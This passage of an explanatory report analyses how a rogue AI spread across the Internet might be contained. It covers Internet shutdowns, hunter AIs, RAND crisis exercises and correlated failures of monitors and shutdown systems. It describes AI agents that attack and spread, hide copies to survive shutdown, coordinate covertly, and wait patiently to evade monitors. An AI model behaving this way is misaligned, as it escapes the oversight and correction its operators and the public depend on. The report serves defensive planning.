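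| Disconnect exchange points and cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites around the world | Satellites, private cables and many connections within countries |

The root servers are probably the easiest of these targets, but attacking them would disrupt people more than it would disrupt a capable AI. Most name lookups would fail after about a day, when saved copies of the records expired. People rely on names because they can't remember long strings of numbers, but a program can store the addresses it needs.

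Internet traffic is concentrated in a small share of the physical connections. More than 1,500 exchange points are active, but by one estimate, 50% to 70% of all Internet traffic in 2016 passed through datacenters in Loudoun County, Virginia. Vermeer thinks disabling the top 10 to 20 exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic.

Slowing network connections would delay copying much more than coordination. Sending the 119-gigabyte model from Air and colleagues' tests takes about 16 minutes at one gigabit per second, but 11 days at one megabit per second. A page of instructions would still take well under a second at the slower speed.

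Even a complete shutdown of the Internet would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove the copies, without the Internet to coordinate the search. OpenAI and Hugging Face had to compare their records to connect the July attack to OpenAI's agents, and doing that by courier would have been much slower. The shutdown would also disrupt banking, emergency services, military operations and the control systems of power and water companies. Vermeer considers attacks on the routing system and the directory feasible, at least temporarily, but he doubts they would stop a clever AI. He thinks it would be impossible to physically disconnect the whole Internet in time.

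### Sending other AI after it

Vermeer's third option is to release programs that spread from machine to machine the way the rogue AI does. One type, which he calls "digital vermin", would run useless calculations on each machine to leave the AI less computing power. The other, "hunter/killer AI", would look for copies of the rogue AI and erase them.

The vermin would have to change themselves fast enough to survive the AI's attempts to remove them. Their makers would presumably want a kill switch to clean up afterward, but the AI might find the switch and use it first. Both types would also need to break into machines the AI already controlled, and the AI might already have fixed the flaws it used to get in.

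A hunter AI that waited for human permission at every step might lose to an opponent with no such limits. But if its makers gave it enough independence to win, they could lose control of it too. Vermeer isn't sure that a hunter could be both controllable and strong enough. The hunter's main advantage would be computing power, because the defenders could give it entire datacenters while the rogue AI had to fight for every machine.

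Vermeer judges these programs more likely to work than a nuclear pulse or an Internet shutdown, though nobody has built them and he calls them highly speculative. They would also cause less collateral damage, because they would be designed to tell infected machines from healthy ones. Defenders could use a nuclear pulse without knowing where the AI is, but it would harm everyone under it, whether or not their machines were infected.

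He suggests using the options in layers, starting with specialized AI, then limiting the Internet, and keeping the pulse as a last resort. The later steps could hamper the specialized AI. It would have trouble reaching new machines once the Internet was down, and a pulse might destroy the datacenters that gave it its advantage.

### RAND's crisis exercise

Vermeer also worked on a RAND exercise about how officials might respond to such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of the exercise, "Robot Insurgency", which RAND ran with different players over two months beginning in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, including former deputy secretaries, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organizations. The participants played the senior officials who advise the president on national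 security. Each session lasted two hours and had two turns.

In the first turn, a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. There were reports of similar attacks worldwide, and the players didn't know who was responsible. By the second turn, set a week later, investigators had confirmed that AI agents had carried out the attack on their own. The agents were spreading through systems around the world and taking over factories. They didn't communicate with anyone, and nobody knew their goals.

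The players most wanted to know who had attacked, because each possible attacker called for a response that conflicted with the others. If it was China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help right away to lock down networks and keep the AI from spreading. A president who mobilized against China in the first week would have had great difficulty asking for that help a week later.

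The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested isolating datacenters that might be compromised, strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. Like the firewall that caught Alibaba's agent, these steps don't depend on knowing who is behind the attack.

In every session, players wanted to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything, but thought the government had little ability to do so. The government would need to know which systems were in use and have arrangements with the companies that made and ran them, some of them foreign. Players' ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating one infected datacenter to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a back channel to China, set up before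 any crisis. In one session, players pointed out that the AI might have compromised ordinary communications, so officials would need a separate way to talk.

They disagreed about whether to ask the public to destroy dangerous machines. Some thought this might be necessary, while others worried that people would destroy equipment needed to end the crisis.

Many players in RAND's exercise thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to the rogue AI. Their view is weak evidence about real systems, because RAND wrote the scenario so that the AI had already spread almost everywhere. The exercise is better evidence of what officials would lack in the first few hours. The July attack on Hugging Face supports the players' concern about attribution, since two companies that were willing to share information still took days to trace it.

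### A game that the players lost

One player has described another exercise, held in Washington and modeled on the *AI 2027* scenario. The players included well-known AI thinkers and former government officials. The AI in the game went rogue so obviously that the players agreed to shut it down internationally and unplugged all the servers. But locking everything down took a few months, and by then a very capable copy was hiding on a few computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that the copy would probably outmaneuver everyone and find a way to expand its power.

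The players in this game decided through discussion that the AI would probably win. Nobody tested whether a model that capable could run on a few ordinary computers, or whether it could grow from there without being noticed, so the result isn't evidence about real systems.

According to the player, things went wrong because unplugging all the servers also turned off the AIs that might have competed with the hidden one. Vermeer's plan would have the same problem if a pulse destroyed the hunters' datacenters. In RAND's sessions, some players wanted a plan to keep developing AI for defense during an attack. That would avoid this mistake but leave more machines running for the rogue AI to take over.

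### What it costs to act late

Players in that game tried to cut off the computing an AI needs, the same defense that OpenAI later built into Control Room. Inside one company, a stop order takes 35 seconds, and its main downside is that it interrupts some research. The players had to cut off computing worldwide over several months, and they still missed a copy of the AI.

One reason is that defenders have to find every copy. Suppose they find and erase each one with a probability of 99%, independently of the others:

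| Copies when the search begins | Average number left | Chance that none are left |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 100 | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.004% |

The weakest-link argument applies to copies just as it does to routes of attack. A search that would almost certainly have succeeded on the first day will almost certainly miss at least one copy once there are a thousand.

Defenders also lose track of where the copies are. If 1,000 of 10 million servers were each running a copy and nobody could tell which, shutting down all 10 million would disable 9,999 unaffected servers for every copy stopped.

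The higher cost also means that officials should be surer before they act. A shutdown that costs C whether or not the threat is real, and prevents harm H with probability e when it is, is worth ordering if the chance p that the threat is real satisfies

p > C / (e × H)

In the earlier example, a 1% chance that the threat was real was enough to justify a pause inside one company. Suppose an Internet shutdown costs $1 trillion and has a 40% chance of preventing $5 trillion in harm. Officials would need to be at least 50% sure the threat was real. If the shutdown had only a 20% chance of working, it would merely break even if they were certain. All these figures are invented, but they show why a late measure can be too expensive to use even when the danger is obvious.

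Vermeer reaches a similar conclusion from the technical side. He thinks existing tools are unlikely to work against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that this makes prevention more important. He also expects advance planning to help, because governments and companies that had already agreed on what to do could coordinate many local shutdowns. The United States would then depend less on a single drastic measure of its own.

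### How dangerous a few surviving copies would be

Missing a few copies matters less if they stay weak. METR's analysis, covered earlier, gave reasons to expect that an AI would grow slowly if it had to hide and pay for its chips. In its example, hidden agents grew by 20% a month. At that rate, if defenders reduced a thousand copies to ten, the survivors would need about two years to return to a thousand, and investigators could keep hunting them in the meantime.

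The remaining copies could recover much faster by breaking into machines. If every copy made one attempt an hour and succeeded 9% of the time, as in the second step of Air and colleagues' repeated trials, ten copies would become a thousand in a little over two days. This estimate is much too pessimistic for most real networks, which have stronger defenses and few suitable chips. But it shows that removing 99% of the copies achieves much less if the rest can steal what they need.

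Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries about a much faster takeover in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on September 12 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). Starting from the Hugging Face attack, he argues that a group of agents with similar goals but greater abilities could have caused catastrophic damage. He writes that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), such a swarm might be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (quoted in Tom's Guide, *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*). He presents this as a worry about what agents could do, not a prediction that they will. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), covers principles for AI legislation and steps Anthropic is taking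 voluntarily.

Several security specialists rejected Amodei's warning. Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that Amodei gave few details about how the takeover would happen. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify called a takeover nearly impossible and very expensive because the Internet runs on so many different networks and technologies. Much the same variety makes the Internet hard for a government to shut down, so an AI that could defeat Vermeer's options might still be unable to take over the Internet.

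Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, argued that a swarm of AI agents is easier to restrain than an ordinary botnet because the agents need a model and the computing power to run it. Criminals can run a botnet on hijacked devices for almost nothing. If the agents use a commercial model, its provider can watch them and cut them off. If they use an open one, someone has to pay for the chips.

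Lee's argument is fairly strong for agents that need to keep thinking, although someone else would pay for agents running on stolen chips. It is weaker for the software they write. Sabin also describes researchers at Calif who used AI models to help build a worm, a program that spreads by itself, which could take over people's WeChat accounts without their clicking on anything. An ordinary worm written by an AI can spread to phones and cheap computers that could never run the AI. A small group of agents could therefore control far more machines than they could run on. Turning the agents off would stop them from improving the worm, but the worm would keep spreading until people fixed the flaw it used.

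Other specialists thought a swarm could do enormous harm without taking over the Internet. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, and could affect the whole world by compromising only a few widely used software providers.

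## How these defenses could fail together

The organizations that would have to stop a rogue AI rely on software from the same few companies. A bank that checks its customers, a cloud company that looks for unusual purchases and an AI developer with a shutdown switch may all use the same security software and the same staff login service. If either fails, all three could lose their defenses at the same time.

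Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. For example, if a power plant keeps three backup pumps in one basement, a single flood can stop all three.

### The beta-factor model

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, describes a simple way to put numbers on this problem, called the beta-factor model. It splits a safeguard's probability of failing, Q, into two parts:

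Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

Here βQ is the probability of a shared failure that disables every safeguard at once, and (1 − β)Q is the probability that a safeguard fails for reasons of its own. Three safeguards then all fail with a probability of about

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)³

Suppose a rogue AI faces three defenses, such as monitoring at a cloud company, payment checks at a bank and a shutdown system, and each fails 20% of the time. These numbers are illustrative. The last column shows the result for five defenses of the same quality.

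| Share of failures that hit every defense (β) | All three fail | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fully independent) | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 10% |

Two extra defenses reduce the risk twenty-five-fold if they are independent, but with β at 0.1 they hardly help. The risk can't fall below βQ, which is 2% here, however many defenses the defender adds. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on safety at the Large Hadron Collider, makes the same point about pairs of safety barriers, where a fairly small shared cause can account for most of the risk that both fail.

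The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared failure always disables everything. The NRC's own risk models use a refinement that counts how many safeguards each failure event hits. If α₁, α₂ and α₃ are the shares of events that hit exactly one, two or three safeguards, all three fail with probability

(α₁Q)³ + 1.5(α₁Q)(α₂Q) + α₃Q

If 90% of failure events hit one defense, 8% hit two and 2% hit all three, the chance that all three fail is 1.4% instead of 2.6%. The NRC can estimate these shares from records of equipment failures, but nobody has such records for defenses against rogue AI. The NRC considers the simpler model useful when information about shared failures is limited.

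A rogue AI, unlike a flood, could look for a weakness that several defenses share. If it learned that three defenses depend on one login service, it could attack that service and, if the attack succeeded, get past all three, even if the service rarely breaks down by accident. The earlier example with twenty routes and one chokepoint was optimistic because it assumed that the chokepoint and the other defenses failed independently.

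### The same computers and the same logins

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed the Windows computers it was meant to protect from intruders. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many belonged to large organizations, and Gradient Flow's *AI Incident Response* describes widespread disruption at airlines, banks and retailers around the world. Technicians had to repair many machines by hand.

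CrowdStrike stressed that this was a technical fault, not an attack. An attacker who gained control of such an update could leave the computers running with their protection off, which would be worse than crashing them because it could go unnoticed.

OpenAI's sandboxes had a shared weak point of this kind in July 2026, the software service that agents turned into a message board, so more sandboxes wouldn't have helped.

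All four families of defense depend on staff being able to log in to networked computers. Cloud employees log in to review suspicious purchases, bank employees to freeze accounts, officials to refuse chip licenses, and engineers to order a shutdown. An attacker that took over the service checking their identities could lock them all out. It could also log in as a cloud employee and approve its own purchases.

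The October guidance from US agencies may not address this enough. It tells companies to monitor the model, the software around it, the computer and the network. In TechRadar, the co-founder of Mitiga objects that this list leaves out identity, meaning the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts. Adding identity records would probably help, but not enough to rely on. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, a NIST workshop found that conventional monitoring of networks, computers and identities may miss unauthorized actions by agents. Participants also noted that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that has access to several connected services.

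### Monitors with the same blind spots

Hugging Face and OpenAI both use AI models to search their records for attacks, because people can't read so many records quickly enough. If the model doing the searching resembles the agent it monitors, it may overlook the same things as the agent.

Long before language models, the researchers Knight and Leveson found a similar problem in software. Versions of the same program written separately by different people failed on some of the same inputs, so programmers could not rely on the versions to outvote one another's mistakes, as they had hoped. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to write, defend and test software, describes a recent repeat of the experiment. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus collected 48 versions of the original program, written by coding agents running 23 different models, and found substantial shared failures.

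Models from different companies also make similar mistakes in other work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the errors rise and fall exactly together. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. On the multiple-choice test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

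These defenses may become more likely to fail together as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both report that more capable models have more similar errors. People will also find better models' mistakes harder to spot and may leave more of the checking to other models, which will be increasingly likely to make the same mistakes.

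Tests of actual safeguards are rarer. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with seven defenses against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In all fifteen pairs that the researchers could measure, the two defenses tended to fail together, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.75. The defenses all protected the same model, so a weakness in that model might seem to explain the correlations.

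But *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which covers a similar, possibly identical, set of defenses, attributes 71% of the association to differences in how easily the model produced each harmful behavior without any defenses. The behaviors that were easier to get out of the model tended to get past every defense. The rest of the association may come from how the researchers built or graded the test. If the same pattern holds for rogue agents, a few kinds of plan will defeat most monitors, and replacing one monitor with another may not change which plans succeed.

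None of this research measured monitors watching a rogue agent. The studies used exams, forecasts and single prompts, which are fairly distant substitutes, so their results are a reason to doubt that monitors are independent but can't be used as an estimate of β.

### Training methods that fail in the same conditions

A monitor could also become untrustworthy for the same reason as the agent it watches. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether methods for making AI systems safe would fail in the same conditions. Ten independent methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in only one of ten billion cases. If they always fail together, all ten fail 10% of the time, so they give no more protection than one method alone.

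Dung and Mai compared seven methods with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the methods are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models: learning from human ratings, learning from an AI's ratings, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one. All three could fail in five of the seven conditions:

- AI abilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals.
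- Narrow training, for example on writing insecure code, produces bad behavior in general.
- Judging a piece of work turns out to be about as hard as doing it.
- Models behave well in training but dangerously in new situations.

A company's agent and a monitor from its competitor may well have gone through similar training. If models tend to become deceptive early, both might be deceptive. Dung and Mai also include collusion between AI systems among their seven conditions, which would directly threaten any defense in which one AI reports on another.

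They suggest combining methods with different weaknesses. In "debate", two AIs argue before a human judge, which might expose deception. "Representation engineering" finds and changes a model's internal representation of concepts such as honesty, without relying on anyone to judge the model's work. By their own ratings, though, both methods could fail if a model behaves well in training and dangerously elsewhere. It is also unclear whether debate works in practice.

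Dung and Mai base their ratings on theoretical argument, which they call highly exploratory, and rate only training methods. They consider monitoring and outside controls promising additions because these work so differently from training. This is a good argument for defenses that cut off a rogue AI's resources. A bank that refuses to open an account stops an AI however well or badly it was trained, provided that people or ordinary software make the decision.

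### One person on call

A firewall, an AI monitor and a bank's fraud system are different technologies, but their alerts may all go to the same person. If that person dismisses 10% of real emergencies as false alarms, adding more detectors cannot bring the failure rate below 10%. OpenAI's response to the June 27 alert failed at this step.

Sending alerts to several organizations would help only if they could respond at different times. Most have fewer staff at night, on weekends and on holidays, and an AI could choose when to act. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. Defenses that wait for a person would then all fail, even if different companies ran them.

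### An AI that waits

Most of these defenses are designed to detect an AI that is taking something it shouldn't have. But suppose an AI manages a company's purchasing well for two years. It buys chips within its budget, pays verified suppliers and never resists being interrupted. The cloud company has a reliable customer, the bank processes ordinary invoices, the authority renews the chip licenses, and nobody has a reason to order a shutdown. By the time the AI turns against its operators, it may control hardware at a site where no one will obey a stop order.

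If one rogue AI in ten were this patient, three otherwise independent defenses would miss nearly 11% of rogue AIs, slightly more than in the example where β was 0.5. Better alarms would barely lower that figure. Limits on all AIs, including well-behaved ones, would help more. For example, a person could have to renew each AI's budget, or a rule could bar any AI from managing both a company's chips and its payments. Unlike an alarm, which is little burden until it goes off, these limits slow down honest work every day.

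Waiting is also risky for the AI. Its developer may retrain or replace it before it has what it needs, and one careless copy could expose the rest. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed little patience and discussed their plans openly.

But even an impatient AI can go unnoticed if it doesn't need anything that defenders are watching. A TechRadar contributor notes that one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on July 18 and that nobody detected it for 72 days. Sending a message takes almost no money or computing power, so limits on either would not have prevented it.

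### Monitors from different model families

The October guidance advises companies to use several monitoring models, ideally from different families, according to the French technology site Clubic. A family is a developer's line of related models, such as Alibaba's Qwen. The National Law Review adds that people investigating an incident should verify the key facts, and that models from outside the agent's family should cross-check them.

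The benefit is likely to be modest. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated when several models, or one model asked repeatedly, worked on the same reasoning problems. If two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions (an invented figure) and their misses have a correlation of r, the probability that both miss the same action is 0.01 + 0.09r.

| Second monitor | Correlation of errors | Both miss |
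|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 1% |
| From a different family | 0.47 | 5.2% |
| Different model, same family | 0.52 | 5.7% |
| Same model asked again | 0.68 | 7.1% |

Using any different model brings most of the improvement, and choosing one from another family adds little. In three of the five sets of results behind these averages, models from the same family made slightly less correlated errors than models from different families.

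*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gives more reason to doubt that models from different families make different mistakes. In its experiment, Google's Gemma and a large Qwen model made more similar mistakes than two Qwen models of different sizes did, which the researchers had not expected. Pairing a model that was reluctant to decide with one that decided readily worked better. Replacing the original judge with the pair whose errors were least like its own improved results by 10 points, compared with 3 points for the group whose errors were most like its own. The researchers tried only six combinations, so these findings are tentative. A company would do better to measure which attacks its monitors miss than to assume that models from different developers miss different ones.

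Defenders also have to decide what to do when monitors disagree. In the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 91%. Yet for 98% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. A majority of monitors could likewise overrule the only one that had noticed an attack. Letting any single monitor raise the alarm would avoid this, but 15 monitors that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless actions would together flag up to 15%.

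Extra monitors also cost money. A second monitor the size of OpenAI's might add another 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors. Using a competitor's model as a monitor could also be a security risk, since the company might have to send it records of secret research. An open model that the company runs itself avoids this, but it may be less capable.

Checks that don't rely on AI are probably more independent. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends barriers that differ in what they measure, the technology they use, the path their signals take or their source of power. An AI company could compare a monitor's report with the datacenter's electricity meter, or with records from the outside systems an agent contacts. The firewall that caught Alibaba's cryptocurrency-mining agent was one such check.

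People can add variety too. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that spots 70%. If their misses are independent, the pair misses only 6%. If the AI spots only hazards that the researcher also spots, the pair still misses 20%.

### Offline backups and separate authorities

A company could keep a way to cut power or network cables by hand, without using its own network. That method would still work if an attacker took over the login service or a bad update crashed the shutdown system. This requires people on site who know which cables matter. Keeping two of them at a datacenter around the clock takes at least nine full-time employees, before allowing for holidays. They also have to practice, which interrupts real work. And a switch that works without a login is easier for a careless or bribed employee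 to misuse.

The backup may not be fully independent of the shutdown system. If the door locks check badges through the company's login service, or the emergency phone numbers are stored on the company's servers, the same fault could disable the shutdown system and keep people from reaching the cables.

Giving several organizations the power to stop a model protects against any one organization being slow, corrupt or compromised. How much it helps depends on how many have to agree. Suppose, again using invented figures, that each of three organizations independently fails to act in 20% of real emergencies and orders a needless stop in 5% of false alarms.

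| Rule | No stop in a real emergency | Needless stop in a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can order a stop | 0.8% | 14% |
| Two must agree | 10% | 0.7% |
| All three must agree | 49% | 0.01% |

Letting any one of the three organizations act alone is the safest rule against a rogue AI, but it causes the most outages, and an attacker needs to deceive only one of them. Requiring two to agree seems a reasonable compromise for a model that hospitals use, while one organization's order may be enough to stop a risky experiment.

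Separate authorities also need separate sources of information. If all three rely on the developer's account of what its agents are doing, one misleading report could lead all of them to wait. The October guidance recommends working with independent outside auditors, according to The Vanguard USA. Auditors can supply separate information only if the developer lets them see its systems, which it may resist doing to protect its secrets.

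### Failing closed and switching defenses off

A defense "fails closed" if the activity it guards stops when it breaks, and "fails open" if the activity continues. OpenAI's Control Room fails closed. The Vanguard USA reports that the guidance calls for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering. Under such policies, agents stop instead of running unsupervised if a shared fault disables every monitor at once.

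Failing closed causes more outages. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about nine hours a year. If agents need three such services and the outages never overlap, they lose about 26 hours a year. An attacker could also exploit the rule by crashing the monitor to stop every system that depends on it, including AI that defenders are using. Failing closed is therefore easier to justify for research than for a power company, which might do better to fall back on older software or human operators.

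Frequent outages also tempt people to switch a defense off. Dung and Mai list unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety as one of their seven conditions, since a company that accepts slower or weaker systems can lose business to one that doesn't. Sometimes there is a legitimate reason to switch a defense off, as when OpenAI turned off safeguards for its July tests.

When people switch defenses off matters as much as how often they do it. Suppose the three defenses in the first example are independent, but people turn each one off 10% of the time. If the times are unrelated, every defense is either off or fails in about 2.2% of cases. If a manager with a deadline always turns all three off together, this rises to 10.7%, even though each defense is off for the same total time. A company could avoid most of that increase by forbidding anyone to switch off a defense while another is off.
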